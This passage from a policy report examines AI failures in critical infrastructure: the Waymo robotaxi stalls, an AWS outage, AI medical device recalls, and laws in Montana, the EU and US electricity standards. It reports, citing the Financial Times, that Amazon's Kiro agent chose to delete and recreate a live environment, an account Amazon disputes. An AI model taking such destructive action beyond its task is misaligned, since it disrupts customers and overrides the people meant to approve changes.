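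The next big test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for the fireworks. This time the city had power, and there was advance planning and a geofence (a digital boundary meant to keep the cars out). Even so, Waymo cars stalled in traffic lanes, shuttle buses got stuck in the same jam, and some of the cars reportedly ran out of battery. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic, and removing some cars took three to four hours.

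This failure had a different cause, so it doesn't show that the blackout fixes were bad. But the recovery plan had a similar weakness because it relied on tow trucks, which need the streets that the stuck cars were helping to block. A full-scale drill in heavy traffic might have exposed this. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, had called for mock disaster drills after the blackout.

Waymo replied that its cars had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup games, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026).

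### What the regulators did

By the end of December 2025, the state regulators, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), had said they were looking into the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the totals three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. In February, the city still didn't know where the cars had stopped or for how long, information it would need for planning.

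San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. It wanted the requirements to grow with the fleet. After the July jam, the mayor made similar demands of the state, summing them up as "Prove it before you deploy it".

The CPUC doesn't appear to have adopted these ideas so far. In August 2026 it let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026), from September, covers permits, airports and the disclosure of where cars may drive, but not emergency planning. On 3 December the commission voted 5–0 to adopt what appears to be the same decision, according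 to IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026). The September proposal left the wider proceeding open, so the CPUC could still return to emergency planning.

State legislators went further with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy (2026). Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that companies will face penalties if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. They must also give emergency crews a contact on site, tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, and report their response times. The law doesn't take effect until July 2028.

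The 30-minute limit is generous. The ambulance's 40-minute delay would probably have exceeded it. The blocked fire crew's case might not have led to a penalty, because the records cover only the ten minutes from the first call to the hotline.

An analysis for the California Legislature describes amendments to the bill that changed a proposed minimum from one remote staff member for every three cars to one for every five. At that ratio, a fleet of 800 cars would require 160 people, four times as many as it would need in the hypothetical blackout and 80 times as many as it would need on an ordinary day. Another version, quoted by CalMatters, required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Planning for the peak seems better than a fixed ratio, provided that the company calculates the peak for a bad day and has enough staff to handle it.

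On 8 July, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to driverless-car companies about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and asked for solutions. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way.

The DMV took its toughest action over a different problem. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did so because the cars kept driving into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets, including those where its cars got stuck. Neither state regulator seems to have published findings on the blackout or penalised Waymo for it.

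### Amazon's 13-hour outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other organisations. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS bills, was down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The failure was small and Cost Explorer isn't critical infrastructure, but the case is relevant because an AI agent reportedly changed a live system, and infrastructure operators may soon let agents do the same.

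*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an article in The Decoder, summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the outage. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but it did not in this case. Employees also described a second incident involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

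Amazon rejects much of this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But it told reporters that the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been a second incident that didn't harm AWS customers.

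The same step was missing whether the AI or the user was to blame, so the dispute over blame matters less than it might seem. Amazon gave the engineer, and so the agent, more authority than the task needed. It later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which would help with mistakes by either a person or an agent.

Amazon may be right that any tool could have done this. But an engineer who has to type the command to delete a live environment has a chance to reconsider, and an agent with full permissions can remove that chance. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish figures that would let anyone check.

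Neither side has explained why recovery took 13 hours. If the agent deleted something that Amazon couldn't quickly restore, a tested rollback was missing too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) notes that even the date of the outage is approximate, so outsiders can't reconstruct the sequence of events as they can for Waymo.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of retail outages, and that a briefing note had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. If so, limiting the AI to an advisory role didn't prevent the failure, because the engineer trusted the advice.

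The newspaper had also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target rewards engineers for using the tools and not for checking the results, though nobody has shown that an engineer skipped a check to meet it.

### Older failures with the same gaps

Neither of the next two failures was caused by AI, but some of the same steps were missing.

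CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on other companies' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. An automatic checker should have caught the fault but had a bug. CrowdStrike also sent this type of update to all its customers at once instead of in stages. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

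CrowdStrike withdrew the update fairly quickly, after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. A vendor can update an AI model on thousands of devices in the same way, and an operator that tests its rollback only on a working device could miss this problem.

On 18 September 2025, engineers at the Australian telephone company Optus failed to divert calls away from equipment they were working on during a firewall upgrade. More than 450 emergency calls failed over more than 13 hours, and authorities linked at least two deaths to the outage. Ordinary calls still worked, so the network looked healthy to the people monitoring it. A test emergency call after the upgrade would have revealed the problem within minutes.

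Optus's customers noticed the failure before the company did. Several told its call centre that they couldn't reach the emergency services, but staff didn't pass the warnings on quickly enough. San Francisco's dispatchers had much the same problem with Waymo's hotline.

The automatic fallback didn't work properly either. A phone in Australia should switch to another company's network for an emergency call if its own network is down. But Optus's towers were still transmitting, so many phones kept trying to use them. An AI can also fail partially, and a fallback that starts only when the AI stops sending commands won't help if it keeps sending bad ones.

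### Comparing the cases

| Case | Realistic test | Limit on how far a fault could spread | Early warning | Quick recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | Apparently missing for a large blackout | Missing: the cars all relied on the same remote assistance | Missing: Waymo added an alert afterwards | Partial: most cars drove on, but at least 63 needed retrieval |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Unclear | Inadequate: a geofence didn't prevent the jam | Unclear | Missing: some removals took three to four hours |
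| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Unclear | Missing: broad permissions and no second approval | Unclear | Slow: 13 hours, for reasons nobody has explained |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 (no AI failure) | Missing: the checker had a bug | Missing: the update went to everyone at once | Worked: withdrawal after 78 minutes | Missing: many machines needed repair by hand |
| Optus, September 2025 (no AI failure) | Missing: no test emergency call | Missing: engineers didn't divert calls | Missing: staff didn't pass on customers' warnings | Fairly quick once engineers knew |

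The third column has a gap in every row, but this is weak evidence that limits prevent failures. If four in five companies lack such limits, five failures picked at random would all have this gap about a third of the time (0.8^5 is 0.33), even if the limits made no difference. These failures also weren't picked at random. Most became well known because the fault spread so far, so it isn't surprising that nothing had contained it.

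Hindsight also makes the gaps look more obvious than they were. After almost any failure, an investigator can find a test that would have caught it, but deciding beforehand which of a hundred possible tests is worth the time is much harder.

The table lists only three failures of services that use AI, two of them from one company. There doesn't seem to be an equally well-documented AI failure from 2026 in energy, telecoms, water or health care. Robotaxis also reportedly stopped in Wuhan, but that would be another transport case. Failures in other sectors may be rare, or they may be harder to see. Waymo's cars stopped in front of thousands of people with phones. If a water company's AI nearly emptied a tank one night and staff refilled it by morning, people outside the company might never find out.

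These cases also cannot show whether AI makes a service less reliable overall. Human drivers block junctions in a blackout too, and engineers caused the Optus outage with no AI involved. To find out which missing steps matter, researchers would also need to know about companies that skipped the same steps and had no failure.

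## How often are these steps left out?

Audits and surveys are a better guide than famous accidents to how often these steps are left out, because they also cover organisations that haven't had a failure. The most detailed audit is probably one from December 2024, but it looked at government agencies rather than infrastructure operators.

### The audit of 17 federal assessments

In October 2023, an executive order gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they are responsible for. They wrote 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for election systems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress, compares all 17 with six basic activities drawn from federal guidance.

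| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 did it partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including how likely and how harmful they are | 0 | 16 did it partly, 1 not at all |
| Work out the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and size of harm |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 1 didn't |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 did it partly, 10 not at all |

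Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk. Without likelihoods, an agency can't estimate expected harm or decide which risks to deal with first.

The remedies were often sensible, such as the backup systems and "kill-switch mechanisms" that one agency listed. But a kill switch can't undo a faulty program that an AI has already written. Nobody can see which risks have no remedy until somebody matches the remedies to the risks. One agency mentioned several strategies for keeping a network reliable but didn't give any of them.

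The agencies blamed the 90-day limit and a lack of data. GAO found another cause in the template that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had given them. The template omitted likelihoods, levels of risk and a match between remedies and risks, the same three things that the assessments lacked. Most agencies said they had followed it, so the gaps may be due less to carelessness than to the template. A water company could leave the same things out of its own review form.

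DHS issued a better template in August 2024. It asked agencies to match remedies to uses of AI but still didn't fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix this quickly, ideally in time for the next assessments in January 2025, and DHS agreed. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, with completion estimated for 31 March 2027. DHS explained that a 2025 executive order had paused work on the wider infrastructure policy while the government reviewed it.

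These were government assessments of whole sectors, so a water company can have an excellent plan even if the federal assessment of its sector is poor, or vice versa. GAO didn't name the sectors behind its findings, because the information might be sensitive, so outsiders can't tell which assessment was the weakest.

GAO accepted potential uses of AI as well as actual ones, so the full marks for identifying uses are less reassuring than they look. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) read reports that agencies had written under the same executive order, and sometimes could not tell what type of AI operators were using, or whether they were using it yet. Their report, from a Georgetown University workshop that Microsoft funded, concludes that nobody knows how many organisations in finance, energy and water use AI, or for what. Without that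 total, it is hard to work out what share of them skip a review.

### What security executives report

In 2026 the Internet Security Alliance, a US industry association, asked senior security people from defence, energy, finance, health care and IT about their problems with AI. Its president, Larry Clinton, describes them as chief information security officers and says each answered the same four questions. The association then used AI tools to look for problems that all five sectors had reported, and Clinton lists eight findings. One is that every sector is adopting AI faster than it can govern it, and that this is true even of a company with a mature, well-funded responsible AI programme.

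The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026) is based on a presentation by Kris Lovejoy of Kyndryl, which runs IT systems for other companies. She reported that existing policies often don't require companies to keep a consistent inventory of their AI, monitor it or retire it, which are steps that a sound review or plan needs. Clinton adds that agents commonly keep their passwords and connections after their job ends. For example, an agent that a water company installed for a summer trial might still be able to change pump settings in December.

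In a written submission, Lovejoy (2026) says that many operators have mature incident response policies, but that these generally assume human decision-makers and deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Such a policy might tell staff to reproduce a fault to find its cause. If the AI gives a different output the second time, they could wrongly conclude that the fault has gone.

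In energy, the missing capability is isolating one faulty part. *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector*, the association's 2026 energy review, reports a presentation by Mike Woods of GE Vernova, a maker of turbines and grid equipment. Woods said the usual response to an attack on operational technology (OT) is still to shut down the site and then repair it. He was talking about attacks, but an operator that can only shut down a whole site would have the same difficulty with an AI that misbehaves. Woods also wanted company boards to ask for evidence, such as exercises of the incident plan and an inventory that names an owner for each AI system. We can't tell from his proposal how many boards already do so.

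Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026) reports that financial companies already rehearse for complicated emergencies. Jon Brickey of Mastercard proposed extending these exercises to AI risks, including the failure of a supplier that many institutions share. This suggests that the current exercises don't cover such risks well, though he gave no figures. Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) reports that defence organisations lack an accepted standard for how reliable an AI has to be in important uses. Reviewers there can measure how often a model is wrong, but they have no agreed threshold for deciding whether it passes.

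The executives know their own systems, and companies have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own defences. But each sector review is based mainly on one presentation, so the project can't provide a rate for any sector. The first question also asked what gaps AI was creating, so an answer of "none" would have been odd. The participants' job titles vary more than Clinton's description suggests. Lovejoy is Kyndryl's head of strategy, Woods is chief of staff to a chief information security officer, and Brickey is a "cybersecurity evangelist". JR Williamson of Leidos, who gave the defence presentation, is a chief information security officer, and he also chairs the association's board.

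The most suspect finding is that all five sectors prefer incentives to uniform mandates, because the association already favoured incentives and used its own "social contract" model as the template for the project. In a later post on the results, Clinton asks for tax incentives, grants and protection from liability. The reports of missing inventories are more credible, since they don't depend on which policy the association wants.

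### From "many" to a percentage

An organisation can have a committee that oversees AI without having tested its fallback. Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* covers 54 health-care organisations and reports that many have set up governance structures but lack the practical means to manage AI risk at scale. Censinet has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells risk-management software to health-care organisations.

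"Many" could mean 20 organisations or 50. Even an exact percentage would be only a rough estimate with a sample this small. If 27 of 54 randomly chosen hospitals had an AI inventory, the true share could be from about 37% to 63%. Hospitals that join a benchmarking study are probably also more interested in the subject than most.

None of these findings shows what share of operators have an AI inventory, an incident plan for AI, a tested fallback or regular drills. The results of a survey on this would depend heavily on how the questions were worded. The water company whose crew needed 100 minutes to save a tank that lasted 90 could honestly answer yes to "Do you have a contingency plan?" A better question would be "When did staff last run the service with the AI switched off, and how long did they take to restore it?"

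Some steps may be missing because nobody is clearly responsible for them. At the Georgetown workshop, a participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. Crichton and colleagues also found that operators have well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI. Without such a channel, when one operator's fallback fails, the others aren't warned and the failure isn't counted in any statistics.

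### Recalls of AI medical devices

Records are much better for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its decisions and recalls. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is similar enough to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a new trial on patients.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. A recall can be a correction or a warning as well as a withdrawal. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, with 109 recalls.

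About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This early cluster seems real, although the 43% could be partly inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had later recalls. Using a method that allows for short histories, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year. The rate was roughly half that in each of the next two years and a quarter of it in the two after.

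Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, about ten times as many recalls per device as private companies. The share with no reported clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients or their past data, was 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones.

These percentages are probably shares of recalls, in which a device with ten recalls counts ten times. Lee and colleagues describe them as shares of recalled devices, but no share of 60 or fewer devices rounds to 77.7%. If they are shares of recalls, about three-quarters or more of all recalls involved devices with no reported validation.

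After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was one of the most important drivers of the recalls, but this association can't establish that the lack of studies caused them.

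The main problem is that nobody chose at random which devices to validate. A scanner with AI inside has motors and wiring that can also fail, and it may be harder to test on patients than a program that reads X-rays. Such scanners would then have more recalls and less validation, even if validation did nothing to prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware.

They didn't adjust for sales either. A device used in 2,000 hospitals has more users to notice a fault than a device used in 20, and large public companies probably sell more. A manufacturer that looks hard for faults may also recall more devices than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early, but present this as a question for further study.

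Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address some of these doubts in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They studied 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024 and distinguished those with no clinical study from those whose public documents didn't show whether one had been done.

| Clinical study | Devices | Devices recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
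| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Between 24% and 44% of the 903 devices had no study, depending on how many of the 180 devices in the last row had one that the company didn't disclose. A hospital can't tell whether a particular device in that row had a study without asking the company.

The raw recall rate is about three times as high for devices without a study, but most of the gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Devices with no information were then recalled 1.39 times as fast as those with a study (95% range 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information goes with more recalls, because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. Hardware made a much bigger difference, with recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software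 with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

The adjusted figure could also be too low. Ren and colleagues adjusted for safety problems that users had reported, but poor testing may lead to recalls through those same problems. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

The most common type of problem reported among the 43 recalled devices was with how people used them, which affected 12 devices. A test on stored scans would probably miss such problems because nobody has to operate the device. Shadow mode in a control room has a similar limitation, since staff don't act on the AI's output.

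Both studies cover only checks made by vendors, so neither would include a trial that a hospital might run itself before relying on a device.

### What nobody knows about energy and water

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project to collect some of the missing information. RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, is working on it with the UK government's AI Security Institute. RAND Europe says there is limited information about where and how infrastructure companies use AI, how much they depend on it, and whether they have suitable safeguards for failure and recovery. There is also no widely adopted way to monitor this. The project has not reported results yet. The plan is to study energy and water in detail and do some work on food and telecoms, using interviews, surveys and workshops.

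It proposes monitoring exposure (how much AI a service uses and relies on), sources of fragility such as staff losing their skills or dependence on one vendor, and how mature the safeguards are.

It makes sense to measure these separately. Suppose two water companies both let AI schedule all their pumps, so their exposure is about the same. One buys its AI from the vendor that supplies all its neighbours, and last ran the pumps by hand four years ago. The other uses a different supplier and practises manual operation every week. An ordinary adoption survey would give both companies the same score, and so would a record of past outages if neither had had one yet. RAND Europe warns that these weaknesses can build up gradually and be hard to detect until something fails.

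A survey of safeguards will still depend partly on what companies are willing to admit. Workshops with regulators and operators and a sample of drill records could help check the answers.

### Which omissions have the best evidence?

The table ranks the omissions by how good the evidence is, best first, not by how common or dangerous they are.

| Omission | Best evidence | Not done, or not disclosed? |
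|---|---|---|
| Estimating both the likelihood and the harm of AI failures, and matching remedies to them | GAO read all 17 federal assessments | Not done in the written assessments, but these were by agencies, not operators |
| A clinical study before an AI medical device goes on sale | Ren and colleagues checked public documents for 903 devices | Not done for 24%, not disclosed for another 20% |
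| Keeping an inventory of AI and retiring old systems | Accounts from security executives, collected by the Internet Security Alliance | Often not done, they say, but nobody counted |
| Writing incident plans that allow for AI | Mainly Lovejoy's account | Often not done, on her account, with no count |
| Testing the fallback and holding drills | Individual failures, such as Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout | Mostly unknown |

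Tested fallbacks come last because there is little evidence on how often operators skip the tests. That lack of evidence doesn't show that operators usually run them. Drills leave little public record, and a water company has good reason not to publish how long its crew takes to reach a pump house, since an attacker could use that information. An auditor could inspect the drill records in private and publish only the totals, much as GAO published its counts without naming the sectors.

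## What does the law require today?

Few laws require operators to rehearse an AI failure. Most of the law that affects AI in infrastructure is general resilience law, which applies because the AI runs on the operator's computers. The table sorts the main duties by who must meet them and when they apply.

| | Before deployment | In operation | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | US grid companies must approve changes to important control systems, and test them at the largest control centres | EU banks must test continuity plans every year. Montana operators need a risk policy | EU operators must tell the vendor and the authorities about serious AI incidents (from December 2027) |
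| Vendor | EU vendors must assess "high-risk" AI (from December 2027) | EU vendors must monitor how it performs (same date) | EU vendors must report serious disruption within two days (same date) |
| Developer | California developers of the largest models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks | They must follow what they published | They must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |

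### Montana's Right to Compute Act

A Montana law deals directly with AI in infrastructure, although its main purpose is to protect computing from regulation. It lets government restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to a law. The governor signed the law on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately.

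The infrastructure section of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was much stronger when the bill was introduced. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. They would also have needed a risk management policy that included a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and they would have had to review the policy every year and test it. A water company that did all this properly would have had much of a sound contingency plan.

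An amended copy from the Montana Legislature strikes out these duties and replaces them with a single weaker one. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) now requires the operator to develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's, but it doesn't have to include a fallback, and nobody has to test it.

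Montana's Act does not require an operator to write the policy until the AI is already running the service, though the operator may write it earlier. The Act sets no deadline after that, imposes no penalty and assigns no regulator to check compliance. A court might decide that the policy is due within a reasonable time, and someone harmed by a failure might cite a missing policy as evidence of negligence, but these possibilities would give a busy company little reason to write one this year.

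If the water company with the pump AI were in Montana, its pump station would count as critical infrastructure under the Act, which uses a list of 22 kinds of facility from Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025). The list, which the state wrote for a trespass law, includes power stations, dams, telephone exchanges, prisons and some steelworks, but not hospitals or payment systems.

It is less clear whether the duty covers the pump AI. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. Much of the surrounding wording closely resembles Colorado's 2024 AI law, in which a consequential decision is one about a person, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. A pump schedule isn't that kind of decision, but a court could reasonably read the term more broadly in a clause about infrastructure.

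The Act also excludes AI that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if its terms of use forbid unlawful content. This exclusion would probably cover the assistant in Thapa and colleagues' example, which recommended an unsafe switching action to tired staff.

Even if the Act covers the pump AI, the company may already comply. A plan "prepared under federal requirements" is enough, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the plan to mention AI. Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency response plan. A plan about floods and burst mains might therefore satisfy the only duty Montana imposes on the use of AI in infrastructure.

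The amendment may also have made it harder for a Montana city or agency to require more. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return to human control as an example of a compelling government interest. The enacted list mentions only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a city could still argue for a tested fallback, but without the shutdown example it lacks what would have been its best argument.

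Several descriptions of the Act are out of date or wrong. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) reports that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but legislators had removed both. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under its original title, which refers to shutdowns. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to compute explained* suggests that Montana's law includes human oversight requirements, but the enacted text has none.

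### Have other states copied it?

No other state appears to have enacted either version, and the bills in other states follow the weaker one or drop the duty. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's enacted clause almost word for word but uses a broader federal definition of critical infrastructure, which could cover hospitals and banks.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is somewhat stricter than Montana's law, which only requires the operator to consider a recognised framework. In Ohio, the operator's policy would have to conform to such a framework and to federal regulations. But the operator could still adopt the policy "within a reasonable period after" deployment, so a review before launch would remain optional.

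All three texts cite an AI standard numbered "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a typing error for ISO/IEC 42001. South Carolina and Ohio seem to have copied both the policy and the error from Montana.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, removed the operator's duty entirely. Its *Right to Compute Act* mentions infrastructure only as an example of something a state may regulate. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) followed that model and passed the House in March 2026 but didn't become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as in interim study. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee.

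| Text | Latest known status | When the policy is due | Return to human control | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Amended | No date, but reviewed every year | Required | Required |
| Montana, as enacted | Law since April 2025 | After deployment | Not required | Not required |
| South Carolina | In committee, January 2026 | After deployment | Not required | Not required |
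| Ohio | Reported by a House committee | Before deployment or within a reasonable time after it | Not required | Not required |
| New Hampshire | Did not become law | No policy required | Not required | Not required |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more demanding, but most of its duties fall on the vendor. The Act uses "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. An operator that builds its own AI is both.

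The strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" AI. In infrastructure, this means AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The infrastructure category doesn't include payment systems. AI in medical devices is covered separately, and its duties start in August 2028.

The definition of "safety component" is therefore important, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed it. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

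The pump AI could be hard to classify. The vendor sells it to cut electricity bills, which sounds like optimisation, but people could die if it empties the tanks before a large fire. The vendor might reply that the local controller rejects unsafe schedules, so the AI's failure alone wouldn't endanger anyone. That's a fair argument if the controller works, but no outsider has checked it. The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI might settle such cases, but they were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

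A vendor can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The vendor must document its reasons and register the system before selling it, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

If the pump AI is high-risk, the vendor must manage the system's risks throughout its life, test it, document how it works, make it keep logs, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. People must be able to oversee it and stop it safely. The vendor may use backup or fail-safe plans to make it robust, but the Act doesn't require them.

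The vendor may then assess its own compliance. Independent bodies help assess some biometric AI, such as facial recognition, but not the infrastructure systems on the same list. Self-assessment is cheaper, and the vendor knows its product best. But it leaves the decision to a company that loses sales while it waits and so still has an incentive to hurry. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover partly offset that incentive.

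The water company's duties are lighter. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the AI performs and keep the AI's logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the AI is dangerous, it must stop using the AI and inform the vendor and the authorities. It doesn't have to test the AI on its own pipes or practise running the pumps by hand.

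Many other users of high-risk AI, including public bodies, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before deployment. The assessment covers how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm happens. The Act exempts AI in the infrastructure category, and the 2026 amendments kept this exemption. There is a case for it, since AI that schedules pumps is unlikely to discriminate against anyone, but it means infrastructure operators don't have to complete the closest thing in the Act to a written review and contingency plan by the organisation using the AI.

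The vendor must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The deadline is normally 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The requirement that a disruption be irreversible is hard to meet, because even a city that loses power for ten hours gets it back. Vendors already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules are exempt from most of these reports.

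None of these rules apply to infrastructure yet. The amendments moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The incident reporting rules are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but they seem to have no practical effect until the definition of high-risk AI applies.

Products already on the market get a further exemption. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A vendor that sells one pump controller in November 2027 could still be selling the same model in 2035. This encourages vendors to launch just before the deadline and might discourage them from improving old products afterwards.

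### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and US companies that break them can be fined more than $1 million a day. The standards weren't written for AI, so it helps to trace how they apply to a single system.

The cybersecurity standards apply to systems whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They probably cover an AI that adjusts voltages in a grid company's major control centre, but probably not one that forecasts the next day's demand, even if a bad forecast left the company short of power.

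The change-control standard, CIP-010, requires the company to keep a record of its software and to approve and document changes. At the most important control centres, the company must also test changes before they go live. The test checks whether a change weakens security controls, such as passwords or limits on network connections. An AI update could therefore pass even if it leads to worse decisions about voltage. If the model retrains itself overnight and the software version stays the same, the company might not treat the retraining as a change.

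CIP-008 requires the company to have a plan for responding to cyber incidents and to test it at least every 15 months. The company must report a serious incident within one hour of identifying it. But the standard covers only malicious acts and suspicious events. If the AI makes a bad decision, the company may have nothing to report under CIP-008. Other rules require reports of large power cuts, whatever the cause, so the main gap is failures that staff catch in time to prevent one.

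The recovery standard, CIP-009, requires plans for restoring failed systems, tested backups and a way to preserve evidence of what went wrong. A table-top discussion can satisfy the test required every 15 months, though the most important systems also need a practical exercise every 36 months. Because the standard is about restoring the computer system, a company could comply by showing that it can reinstall the AI quickly, but reinstalling it would help little if the AI caused the failure.

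A separate standard, EOP-008, comes closer to requiring a fallback. The company must be able to keep operating if it loses its main control centre, with backup functions working within two hours, and it must test this every year. But if the backup centre runs the same AI, the test does not show that the company could cope with a fault in the model.

The company could follow all four standards carefully and still never practise controlling voltage without the AI.

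### Finance

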